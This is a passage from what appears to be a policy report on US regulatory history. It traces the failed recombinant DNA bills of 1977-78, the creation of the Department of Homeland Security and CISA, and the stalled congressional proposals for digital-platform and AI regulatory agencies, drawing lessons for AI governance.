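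Environmental Law Reporter took this as evidence that ordinary residents could learn the subject and vote on it intelligently. Researchers mostly saw it as the start of a patchwork of state and local rules. Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York also held hearings, and some states were considering laws.

The local disputes gave scientists a reason to want federal legislation. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that many of them urged Congress that spring to set uniform national rules. Cambridge did not want Congress to decide without the city's involvement. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire* reported in May that the city council had asked the Senate committee to wait until the city received copies of the bills.

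### A commission or the health department

Fredrickson counts 12 bills on recombinant DNA in the 1977-1978 Congress. The first, from Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas, would have made researchers liable for any injury they caused, even if they had not been negligent.

On April 1, 1977, Kennedy introduced S. 1217 for President Jimmy Carter's administration. The bill would have put the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) in charge of adopting the NIH guidelines as interim standards, licensing laboratories and sending inspectors. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* called the bill precedent-setting because researchers would have had to register each project before starting it, even if it was privately funded.

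In his speech introducing the bill, Kennedy had already raised the idea of a stronger measure, a commission within HEW with most of its members from outside biomedical research. By July his committee had rewritten the bill to create a freestanding commission. The committee argued that HEW should not regulate the research because NIH, which was part of HEW, financed much of it. Congress had divided the Atomic Energy Commission three years earlier for a similar reason.

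In June, Representative Paul Rogers of Florida introduced a competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977), which left the power with HEW. Sullivan, in *Legislating the Laboratories*, compared the two bills that summer:

| | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 11-member National Recombinant DNA Regulation Commission | Secretary of HEW |
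| Role of outsiders | Six commissioners who had never worked in biological research | Advisory committee of 17, most of them not engaged in DNA research |
| Licensing | By the commission | Details left to the government |
| Inspection | Commission's own inspectors | Local committees could inspect under federal supervision |

One bill allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, and the other allowed fines of up to $50,000. The Senate committee expected its commission to cost about $3.6 million in the first year and to have about 50 inspectors.

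Congress mainly argued about who would enforce the safety standards and whether cities and states could add to them. The standards were hardly in dispute. In his paper *The Recombinant DNA Act*, written while he was a House subcommittee aide, Zimmerman says everyone expected them to be the NIH guidelines.

### Why no bill passed

Scientists organized against the Senate bill in the summer of 1977. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis biologist, brought together the leaders of more than two dozen scientific groups. They objected to the cost of a new bureaucracy, to fines on top of the loss of a license, and to a commission on which biologists would be a minority. Protests were also signed by 277 participants at two Gordon conferences, the series where scientists had first asked for a study of the risk. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal political group, compared the proposed controls to Soviet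 control of genetics under Trofim Lysenko, when officials punished scientists for their theories. Sullivan thought the comparison questionable because the bill dealt with the safety of research rather than the truth of theories.

This campaign probably explains the commission's defeat, but not why Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA. Halvorson told Fields that the bill approved by the House subcommittee met most of his coalition's principles.

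Scientists also had new evidence. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had developed a version of K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, that was too weak to multiply outside special laboratory conditions. In June about 50 researchers met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and heard about tests in which K-12 failed to colonize human volunteers. Their chairman reported on July 14 that they all agreed adding DNA to K-12 could not turn it into an epidemic germ.

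The Falmouth finding did not immediately persuade the Senate committee, which filed its report in favor of a commission eight days later. The finding concerned only epidemics from one strain, and the historian Susan Wright later argued that scientists presented it as settling other questions too, including the danger to laboratory workers. Histories usually say Kennedy backed away from the commission in late September. He cited the new evidence, but he was also under pressure from scientists, and some senators preferred to leave the power with HEW. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most to him. In October the Senate set S. 1217 aside at the request of Majority Leader Robert Byrd.

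The nearest thing to an accident was a breach of the rules early in 1977, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with a different plasmid. NIH did not learn the details until the journal *Science* investigated that autumn. Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois questioned the researchers and Fredrickson at a hearing in November, and warned the researchers that they might bring regulation on their colleagues. But nobody had fallen ill, and the hearing did not revive the bill.

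In early 1978 House members tried again with H.R. 11192, which dropped most of the detail that had slowed the earlier bills. It would have applied the NIH containment rules to everyone for two years, with fines of $5,000, and created a commission that could only study the subject. Fredrickson endorsed the bill. It cleared committee but never reached the House floor (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

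This modest bill failed even though it no longer included the new regulator that scientists had fought. Members still disagreed about preemption, or whether federal law should override state and local rules, an issue that has also divided Congress over AI. Universities lobbied for strong preemption and environmental groups against it. Stanford University Medical Center (1977) had complained to Kennedy that without preemption scientists would face the same debate in every town. The 1978 bill would have let a local rule stand only if it was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment. Zimmerman expected this clause to cause the most intense debate.

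Preemption made agreement harder, but there is little evidence that it decided the outcome, because neither chamber held a vote that depended on it. Fredrickson describes a gradual loss of interest among legislators during 1977 and 1978, which is more consistent with the lack of any injury than with a deadlock over one clause. Drug disasters had led Congress to pass stalled bills in 1938 and 1962, but the sponsors of the recombinant DNA bills could point only to a possible harm that looked less likely each year.

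### What filled the space

NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978. The new version exempted many experiments that scientists now considered harmless and set out a procedure for further changes. HEW added 14 members to the NIH advisory committee, including six who were not biologists. HEW Secretary Joseph Califano also asked the FDA and the EPA to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research.

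The rules became looser as evidence accumulated. In 1981 NIH exempted most work with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of experiments. Two scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In 1980 Stevenson had introduced a bill that would have required private researchers only to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

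Some cities and states kept their own rules. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* reports that one company gave up a planned site in Somerville, next to Cambridge, because of proposed restrictions and an alderman's opposition.

NIH had designed its system for laboratory research, but by the 1980s companies wanted to sell products and use altered organisms outdoors. In May 1984 a federal judge stopped an NIH-approved experiment in which researchers would have put engineered bacteria on California potato plants to prevent frost damage. It would have been the first deliberate release of its kind.

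In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among existing agencies. The FDA would review foods and drugs, and the Agriculture Department would cover plants, plant pests and animal vaccines. The EPA would handle microbes used as pesticides and, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, many other new commercial microbes. NIH kept its guidelines for research. The framework rested on the view that genetic engineering was not dangerous in itself, so agencies should judge a product by its features and intended use.

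President Ronald Reagan's administration did not need a vote in Congress for this because it created no new powers. Agencies therefore had to fit biotechnology into statutes written for other purposes. The EPA regulated new microbes as chemicals, and the FDA later treated the altered DNA in an engineered animal as an animal drug. In 2011 the Agriculture Department decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant grass because the maker had not used a plant pest to produce the grass. The FDA had faced a similar gap in its authority with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

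### Whether restraint was wise or lucky

The case for restraint is that the feared epidemic never came and the research proved valuable. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. NIH could relax its rules within a few years because they were only guidelines, and Fredrickson had deliberately avoided the formal procedures of a regulatory agency. Even so, he admits the 1976 guidelines were practically frozen for two and a half years. A commission with its own licenses and inspectors might have kept strict rules longer.

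This argument is stronger against Kennedy's commission than against any legislation. The 1978 House bill would have expired after two years and let the Secretary exempt harmless work quickly. It would also have given the government the right to inspect private laboratories.

Those who think Congress was lucky can point out that nobody knew in 1977 how the evidence would turn out. Fredrickson concedes that the scientists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection. They overestimated the danger, but the same ignorance could have led them to underestimate it. The San Francisco case also showed that NIH could miss a violation for months at a university it funded. If a company had refused to follow the guidelines, the government would have had no clear power to stop it.

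Researchers deliberately paused the experiments they feared most, then worked under containment while they tested the risk. But this arrangement depended on NIH paying for most of the research, which let it impose rules on scientists without a new statute. Conditions on federal grants would have little effect on privately funded frontier AI.

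## The Department of Homeland Security, 2002

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2002, fourteen months after hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. The department is a good test of how a very large shock affects the design of an agency, because the attacks were a far larger shock than a boiler explosion or a poisoned medicine. Terrorism differs from the technological risks in the other cases, since the hijackers deliberately used ordinary airliners as weapons and no company was selling a dangerous new product.

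### A proposal from before the attacks

The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century had already proposed a homeland security agency in its *Road Map for National Security*, published in January 2001. The commission is usually called the Hart-Rudman Commission after its co-chairs, the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. Its members included James Schlesinger, who had run the Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1970s. They warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years and that the government had no coherent structure for dealing with one.

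The commission proposed a National Homeland Security Agency, built on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief. The Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol would move into the new agency. These three guarded the borders but belonged to the Transportation, Treasury and Justice departments respectively, whose leaders mostly had other priorities. The commission also wanted Congress to reorganize its committees.

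In December 2000, a panel led by Governor James Gilmore of Virginia proposed a rival plan for a White House office with a Senate-confirmed director. The director would use the budget process to coordinate about 40 parts of the government but would not run any of them.

Hart and Rudman presented their findings to a Senate subcommittee on April 3, 2001 (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* counts their report among several unheeded warnings. Ten days after the September 11 attacks, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on whether the government was organized for such threats and reprinted the full report in the record (*Responding to Homeland Threats*, 2001). This time, the right committee already had a proposal when the policy window opened.

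### The airport screeners and the White House office

Congress dealt with airports first. Airlines had been hiring private contractors to screen passengers, and the September 11 hijackers had passed through their checkpoints. In October 2001 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make the screeners federal employees. House Republicans preferred to keep contractors under federal supervision, but the final law largely followed the Senate bill. President George W. Bush signed it on November 19, ten weeks after the attacks.

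The law created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inside the Transportation Department and gave it a year to put federal screeners in nearly every commercial airport. The TSA hired tens of thousands of people and met the deadline. Its task was unusually clear, and no existing federal agency had to give up a large staff to it.

Bush initially handled the wider problem without Congress. On October 8, 2001, he created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House by executive order and put Tom Ridge, the former governor of Pennsylvania, in charge. Ridge could coordinate agencies but had no power over their budgets. He said his access to the President gave him all the authority he needed.

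The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003), a history of the legislation, describes how poorly this worked. By January 2002 other officials were resisting Ridge's plans to consolidate the border agencies. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him. A Defense Department aide explained, "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions."

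Ridge also refused to testify before Congress, on the ground that he was a presidential adviser. He turned down requests from both the chairman and the senior Republican of the Senate Appropriations Committee. When he declined an invitation from a House subcommittee that controlled White House funding, he put that funding at risk. He offered informal briefings instead, but the dispute continued.

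### Why Bush changed his mind

Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut had introduced a bill for a department, broadly following the Hart-Rudman plan, on October 11, 2001, three days after Bush's order. The administration still publicly opposed a new department in March 2002, but on April 23 four senior officials, including Ridge and the White House chief of staff, began secretly drafting a plan for one. On May 22 Lieberman's committee approved an expanded version of his bill, 7 to 3. Bush announced his own plan on June 6.

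| | Lieberman's bill, as his committee first approved it | Bush's bill, June 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Main units moved | Eight, two of them only in part | About two dozen |
| Employees | About 119,500 | Almost 170,000 |
| Personnel rules | Existing civil service system | New system written by the Secretary and the government's personnel office |
| White House coordination | New office with a Senate-confirmed director | Ridge's existing office |

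*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) offers two explanations. The first is that Bush did not want to be on the losing side of a major issue, which is consistent with the dates. The second, more contentious explanation is that the administration wanted such a large department because it would weaken domestic programs unrelated to terrorism. An agency with new security duties and no additional money would have to take staff from its older work, such as the Coast Guard's environmental regulation.

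As evidence, Cohen and colleagues cite Bush's pledge that the merger would not need extra money and the White House's willingness to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Some of the administration's aides had also warned that a large merger carried security risks. But Cohen and colleagues leave it to historians to determine how far officials intended to weaken those programs. A simpler explanation for the department's size is that a small group drafted the plan in about six weeks, and moving whole agencies was quicker than working out which of their functions concerned security.

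Neither Bush's proposal nor the main congressional bills used a definition of homeland security to decide what belonged in the department. The earlier Hart-Rudman plan was at least limited to disaster response, the borders and vital infrastructure. Because pressure to act was so strong, officials could add agencies without justifying each one.

### The fight over civil service rules

House leaders moved the bill quickly by limiting the power of the standing committees. A dozen committees reviewed the parts within their jurisdiction, and several tried to keep the agencies they oversaw where they were. The Transportation Committee wanted to leave the Coast Guard and FEMA out of the new department. A temporary select committee under Majority Leader Dick Armey then wrote the version for the floor and ignored much of this advice. The House rejected an amendment to keep FEMA independent and passed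 the bill on July 26, 295 to 132.

The main obstacle in the Senate, which Democrats narrowly controlled, was the personnel system. Bush wanted the Secretary to have wide freedom over hiring, pay, discipline and union rights, and argued that the department had to be able to reassign staff quickly as the threat changed. Lieberman's bill kept the existing protections. Unions and most Democrats feared that managers would use the new freedom to reward political loyalty and get rid of unions.

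Senator Ben Nelson of Nebraska offered a compromise in September, but Bush would accept only a version close to his own. The two parties between them blocked every attempt to end debate, including two votes on September 26 and one on October 1. The Senate then set the bill aside until after the midterm elections.

Bush made the delay a campaign issue. In a September speech in New Jersey, he said the Senate was "not interested in the security of the American people." In Georgia, the Republican candidate Saxby Chambliss ran a television advertisement that showed Osama bin Laden and Saddam Hussein and attacked Senator Max Cleland for voting against Bush's homeland security proposals. Cleland, who had lost three limbs in Vietnam, supported Lieberman's version of the department. He lost his seat, and Republicans won control of the Senate. The effect of the personnel dispute on the election is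 hard to separate from that of Bush's general popularity at the time, but many Democrats concluded that the dispute had hurt them.

The outgoing Congress returned on November 12, and Armey introduced a new bill that gave Bush most of what he wanted on personnel. The House passed it 299 to 121 the next day, under a rule that allowed no amendments. The Senate passed the same text 90 to 9 on November 19. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, less than six months after announcing his plan.

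The personnel system that had delayed the law never fully took effect. Unions sued, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against central parts of the new labor rules, which the department later abandoned.

### What moved and what stayed out

Gold's *Summary of Department of Homeland Security Legislation* (2002) says the act merged 22 agencies and 170,000 employees, and calls the merger the largest federal reorganization since the creation of the Defense Department in the 1940s. Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security* puts the number of employees at about 200,000, and Cohen and colleagues put it at nearly 250,000. The lowest figure comes from plans made in 2002, when the TSA was still hiring. By any of these counts, the merger was many times larger than the one that created the Environmental Protection Agency.

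Besides the four agencies in the Hart-Rudman plan, the department took in the TSA, the Secret Service, the rest of the immigration service, and various laboratories and small offices. The two main counterterrorism agencies, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Central Intelligence Agency, stayed out, although much of the criticism after the attacks concerned their failure to share what they knew. The FBI transferred only two units, with 810 employees in total. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stayed out.

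The department also acquired much unrelated work. The Coast Guard brought responsibility for marine safety, including the federal inspection of ships' boilers and hulls that had begun with the steamboat acts. Congress ordered the department not to neglect such functions, but Cuellar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* describes the Coast Guard's regulatory work as under pressure from budget changes and new missions. Some legislators from both parties had foreseen this pressure and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

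### How well the merger worked

The act gave the department 60 days to come into existence and set March 1, 2003, as the date for moving its main agencies. *The Department of Homeland Security* (Painter, 2023) quotes later testimony from two former officials. Thad Allen, a former head of the Coast Guard, recalled that the department started in the middle of a budget year with no appropriation of its own, and that some senior officials waited up to a year for confirmation. Richard Skinner, a former inspector general, said the merger brought in the operations of 22 agencies but not the management staff to support them. For years the agencies kept their own systems for personnel, computers and property.

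The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programs in January 2003. In 2007 it reported that the department had generally met 78 of 171 performance expectations and had made less progress in management than in its security work. Auditors first gave the department's accounts a fully clean opinion in 2013. GAO gradually narrowed its concerns, but in 2023 it still listed the department's computer systems and financial management as high-risk.

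The absence of another domestic attack on the scale of September 11, which defenders cite, is weak evidence for the merger because the government also strengthened cockpit doors, changed how it shared intelligence and pursued al-Qaeda abroad. GAO's findings show that consolidation took far longer than the law's timetable implied, but they can't settle whether the merger helped because they don't show how the 22 agencies would have performed separately.

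The department's most visible failure was its response to Hurricane Katrina. The storm hit the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. FEMA was slow to deliver supplies and evacuate survivors. Hart and Rudman had wanted to build their agency around FEMA, but it had become one small part of a department concerned mainly with terrorism, and had lost staff and control of some preparedness grants. Michael Brown, FEMA's director during the storm, told senators in 2006 that he had gone straight to the White House because dealing with the Secretary would have wasted his time.

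FEMA's place in the department was only one cause of the failure. Brown had little experience with disasters before he joined FEMA, the levees were badly built, and state and city officials made serious mistakes. FEMA had also responded poorly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was an independent agency. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the department but returned most of its preparedness work, required its head to have emergency management experience, and restricted the Secretary's power to take away its functions.

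### The committees that kept their jurisdiction

Congress reorganized the executive branch much more readily than it reorganized itself. Early in 2003, each appropriations committee set up a single subcommittee for the department's budget, but the committees that write other legislation kept their jurisdiction over parts of the department.

In July 2004 the national commission that investigated the September 11 attacks urged each chamber of Congress to put one committee in charge of overseeing homeland security. A task force of 22 senators drew up a plan to take jurisdiction from nine committees. By the time the Senate voted that October, other committees had won back much of the jurisdiction the plan would have taken from them. Governmental Affairs added "Homeland Security" to its name and gained oversight of the department's management, but committees such as Judiciary, Commerce and Finance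 kept jurisdiction over major agencies.

The House made its homeland security committee permanent in January 2005, after chairmen of several powerful committees fought to limit its jurisdiction. David Dreier, who led the Rules Committee, defended the overlap between committees as "purposeful redundancy". Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York said that 88 committees and subcommittees still had jurisdiction over homeland security. Later counts passed 100, though some included informal groups of members.

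Several committees may catch problems that one would miss, as the narrow outlook of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy suggests. But divided jurisdiction makes an agency's basic law hard to revise. In 2017 the House passed a bill to reauthorize the department, but the Senate never voted on it. Three years later the Center for a New American Security, a research group, was still urging Congress to update the department's charter to match its work (CNAS 2020).

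### The 2018 cybersecurity agency law

Congress created another agency within the department, with almost no public attention. Since 2007 the National Protection and Programs Directorate had helped protect federal computer networks and vital infrastructure such as power grids. Its officials complained that companies could not tell from its name what it did. On November 16, 2018, President Donald Trump signed a law that renamed it the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and gave it its own director and divisions.

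The law did not change existing regulatory powers, so companies had little to oppose. Both chambers approved it without a recorded vote. The agency had 2,671 civilian employees in September 2022.

*Paths to an AI Agency* (Kelly, 2024) compares several agencies, including these two, and concludes that small ones are easier to create. CISA did arouse much less conflict than the department, but without a crisis to hurry Congress, its bill still took 16 months to become law.

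After a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021, Congress expanded CISA's powers. In March 2022, it directed the agency to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours.

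## Proposals for a digital technology regulator, 2014-2025

Between 2014 and 2025, scholars and members of Congress proposed new federal agencies for robots, algorithms, personal data, online platforms and AI, but Congress created none of them. No committee voted on the main bills for a digital regulator, whereas a committee had approved the 1977 bill for a recombinant DNA commission.

### A robotics commission and an FDA for algorithms

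Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, opened *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings, 2014) with a federal investigation of Toyota cars. Owners had reported that their cars were accelerating on their own, and Congress told the Transportation Department to look for electronic causes. The department's car safety agency lacked the expertise, so it asked NASA, whose engineers found no electronic fault. Calo argued that the government could not keep borrowing space engineers as robots became common.

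Calo thought robots raised related problems that each agency was learning about separately and slowly. A robot can injure people as well as mishandle data, and it may act in ways its operator could not predict. Criminal and injury law depends on what someone intended or could foresee, so a victim might have nobody to hold responsible. One mistake by lawmakers that he cited was Nevada's 2011 definition of self-driving cars, which was so broad that it covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems. The legislature had to replace it.

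Calo's Federal Robotics Commission would have started as a handful of engineers and legal experts. It would have funded research, advised bodies such as the FAA on drones and the Securities and Exchange Commission on automated trading, and filed briefs in court. Calo called a full enforcement agency "deeply inadvisable" at that stage. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* questioned whether an advisory body would stay advisory. The suspicion was fair, since Calo wanted the "kernel of an agency" that could regulate later.

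Calo conceded that existing bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could do some of this advising. In 2023 the Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, so part of his idea came about without a new agency.

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a much more powerful regulator. Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wanted it to approve some machine-learning systems before they could be sold. The agency would sort algorithms into five types, from fixed sets of instructions to systems that could improve themselves, and leave most of them alone. A company with a dangerous product would have to prove that the product met a performance standard. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, might have to show with 95 percent confidence that the car would be in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million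 miles. The agency could approve the software for highways only, and penalize a company that sold it for other roads.

Tutt gave several reasons for creating a single federal agency. The same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two regulators could treat it differently. Lawsuits would correct harm too slowly, because even an algorithm's programmers often could not explain why it failed. Existing safety agencies each had authority over a small part of the field and little motive to become expert in the rest.

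Tutt also noted that crises had repeatedly led Congress to expand the FDA's powers, so he urged Congress to create the new regulator before algorithms caused a crisis. The sulfanilamide and thalidomide cases support his warning about harm, but they give little reason to expect Congress to act early. In both cases, reformers had sought more authority for the FDA beforehand, and their bills had stalled.

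### Bills on personal data and online platforms

The first proposals in Congress dealt with personal data. In November 2019 Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, both California Democrats, introduced the Online Privacy Act. It would have given people rights to see, correct and delete the data that companies held about them, and created a Digital Privacy Agency of up to 1,600 employees to enforce those rights.

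Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a data protection agency in February 2020 (Roll Call, *Gillibrand proposes data protection agency that could enforce its own rules*, 2020). According to BigDATAwire (2021), her first bill covered companies that had $25 million in revenue, earned at least half their revenue from selling personal data, or handled data on 50,000 or more people, households or devices. The bill died in committee, and she introduced a new version with Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in June 2021. According to IAPP's *Gillibrand reintroduces Data Protection Act* (2021), the agency would take over the Federal Trade Commission's privacy enforcement and review the privacy effects of mergers that transferred data on at least 50,000 users.

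The Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal. *Data Protection Act of 2021 (Gillibrand) Section-by-Section* therefore specified that the President could dismiss the proposed agency's director at will.

In May 2022, Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado proposed a Federal Digital Platform Commission, which focused on the companies themselves rather than on data. His office's announcement, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), cited the creation of the FDA in 1906 as a precedent. That example supports using an existing agency instead, because in 1906 Congress assigned food and drug regulation to a bureau already in the Agriculture Department.

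Bennet's first bill never got past the Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk. He tried again in May 2023 with Peter Welch of Vermont, and this time the text covered AI-generated content. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* would have worked as follows:

- Five commissioners would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The section on commissioners contained no removal protection.
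- The commission could designate "systemically important" platforms and require audits of their algorithms and public assessments of the harm they might cause.
- A Code Council of 18 people would draft standards for the commission to consider. Platforms would hold six seats, public interest groups and academics six, and technical experts six.
- Fines on a company could reach 15 percent of its global revenue each year. For Meta, which took in about $135 billion in 2023, that would have meant about $20 billion.
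- The commission's authorized budget would rise from $100 million to $500 million a year. The whole FTC received about $430 million in 2023.
- After at least five years, an independent panel would advise Congress on whether to keep the commission.

In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a 158-page bill to create a Digital Consumer Protection Commission. Warren's office said in *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023) that the commission would share enforcement with the FTC and the Justice Department. The bill would also restrict self-dealing by large platforms, limit targeted advertising, and require the largest platforms to have American owners or an American subsidiary.

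Its most unusual feature was a licensing office. A platform would need a license once it passed certain thresholds for users and sales (Lenhart 2023, *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*). Its chief executive and two other senior officers would have to certify every year that it was following the rules. The office could revoke the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed people and that the company had not corrected. The license would cover a large company's operation as a whole, whereas Tutt had proposed approval for individual products.

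| Bill | First introduced | Head | Main subject | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eshoo-Lofgren | 2019 | Director | Personal data | Write privacy rules and fine violators |
| Gillibrand | 2020 | Director | Personal data | Take over the FTC's privacy enforcement |
| Bennet, later Bennet-Welch | 2022 | Five commissioners | Online platforms and their algorithms | Fines of up to 15 percent of revenue |
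| Warren-Graham | 2023 | Five commissioners | The largest platforms | Revoke a license to operate |

All four bills stopped at referral to committee, the step before a hearing or markup. For example, LegiScan lists only one action for the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Warren and Graham introduced it.

### The turn to AI

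On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing or registering AI models above a certain level of capability, and he supported a new agency to do it. Two days later, when Bennet and Welch introduced their bill, Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reported that the hearing had given Bennet's idea new momentum.

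The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a short framework that September. They proposed an independent body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose AI or used AI in high-risk settings. They held a hearing on the framework but did not turn the licensing plan into a bill.

Later AI proposals relied more on existing departments. In April 2024 Mitt Romney of Utah and three other senators listed a new agency as one of several ways to oversee the most dangerous models. The bill that Romney and his colleagues introduced that December put a review office in the Commerce Department instead, and it expired with that Congress two weeks later. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who deployed a system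 without taking part. The Senate did not vote on that bill in 2025. (Several members offered new AI bills in 2026.)

### Why the bills stopped in committee

Existing agencies could already handle some of the harm, which weakened the case for a new one. The FTC could act against deceptive practices in most industries, the Justice Department enforced antitrust law, and agencies such as the FDA oversaw AI in their own fields. Techdirt's *Senators Warren & Graham Want To Create New Online Speech Police Commission* criticized the Warren-Graham bill, arguing that most of the work was already the responsibility of the FTC and the Justice Department.

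The sponsors did not think partial authority was enough. Bennet's office (2023) argued that the FTC and the Justice Department lacked expert staff, had to watch the whole economy and acted only after problems appeared. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that supported Gillibrand's bill, described the FTC as "lacking basic competence for privacy protection".

Plans to strengthen the FTC got further than plans to replace it. In November 2021 the House passed a large budget bill with $500 million for a privacy bureau inside the FTC, but the Senate never passed it. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would also have created an FTC privacy bureau. Neither chamber held a floor vote on the act, although MacCarthy (2023), in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, says it "almost made it through Congress".

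The FTC's existence can therefore help explain why Congress did not create a new agency, but not why it also failed to strengthen the FTC. The 2022 privacy act ran into a dispute over preemption, much as the recombinant DNA bills had. California's leaders objected that the act would override their state's privacy law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with them. Eshoo cast one of the two votes against it in committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it because she thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

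Rivalry between committees is a weaker explanation for the failure of the agency bills. The Bennet and Gillibrand bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which already oversaw the FTC and would probably have overseen the new agency, so its chair had little jurisdiction to lose. But neither Bennet nor Gillibrand sat on that committee, whereas Warren Magnuson had chaired it when he promoted the product safety law. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wrote their bill as an amendment to an antitrust statute, which helps explain why it went to the Judiciary Committee. Graham was the senior Republican there, but the bill did not advance.

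Industry opposition affected technology legislation in general. Competition Policy International, a publisher on competition law, blamed the long delay on "powerful lobbying interests" and fears of slowing innovation. It is harder to show that lobbying stopped these bills, because companies had little reason to fight hard against a bill that no committee had taken up.

The companies also disagreed with one another about AI. Microsoft joined OpenAI in supporting a new agency in 2023. Google preferred to have existing regulators draw on NIST's expertise, and IBM's chief privacy officer told senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Support from the leading developers did not last, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

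Disagreement over what the regulator should prevent probably hurt the proposals more. In their bill's findings, Bennet and Welch blamed platforms for hurting small businesses, local newspapers, children's mental health, privacy and minority communities, and for spreading disinformation. Warren spoke mainly about monopoly and privacy, while Graham spoke about bullied children and human trafficking. Many other Republicans were more worried that platforms were censoring conservatives, and they saw a federal commission with power over disinformation as a threat.

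A longer list of harms could attract more sponsors, but it also gave more members something to oppose. Rules about how platforms rank or remove posts raise First Amendment problems that rules about boilers and medicines did not. The sponsors of the digital bills also had no figure comparable to the rough estimate of deaths and injuries that the National Commission on Product Safety had given Congress.

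### The Cambridge Analytica affair

A major scandal preceded all of these bills, although the lack of a focusing event is another common explanation for their failure. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their permission. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, which also collected information about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that the firm might have received data on up to 87 million people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before committees of both chambers in April.

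The affair was sudden and visible, and the public and most members of Congress learned of it at the same time, as Birkland's definition requires. The harm was much less clear. Nobody died, and most people could not tell whether the misuse of their data had harmed them. Many researchers doubted that the firm's personality profiles had changed many votes. Opinions about the scandal were also hard to separate from opinions about Trump's election.

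No bill to create an agency was ready either. EPIC had long supported a data protection agency, but Eshoo and Lofgren did not introduce their bill until twenty months after the story broke. In the meantime, California passed its own privacy law in June 2018, which made the later argument over preemption harder to settle.

The FTC's response further reduced the pressure on Congress. Facebook was already under a 2012 FTC order that barred it from misleading users about their privacy. In July 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion for violating that order, by far the agency's largest privacy penalty. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so the penalty depended on Facebook's earlier misconduct. The FDA had relied on a similar technicality in the elixir case, and Walter Campbell publicized it to ask for more power. The $5 billion fine instead made the FTC's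 authority look stronger than it was.

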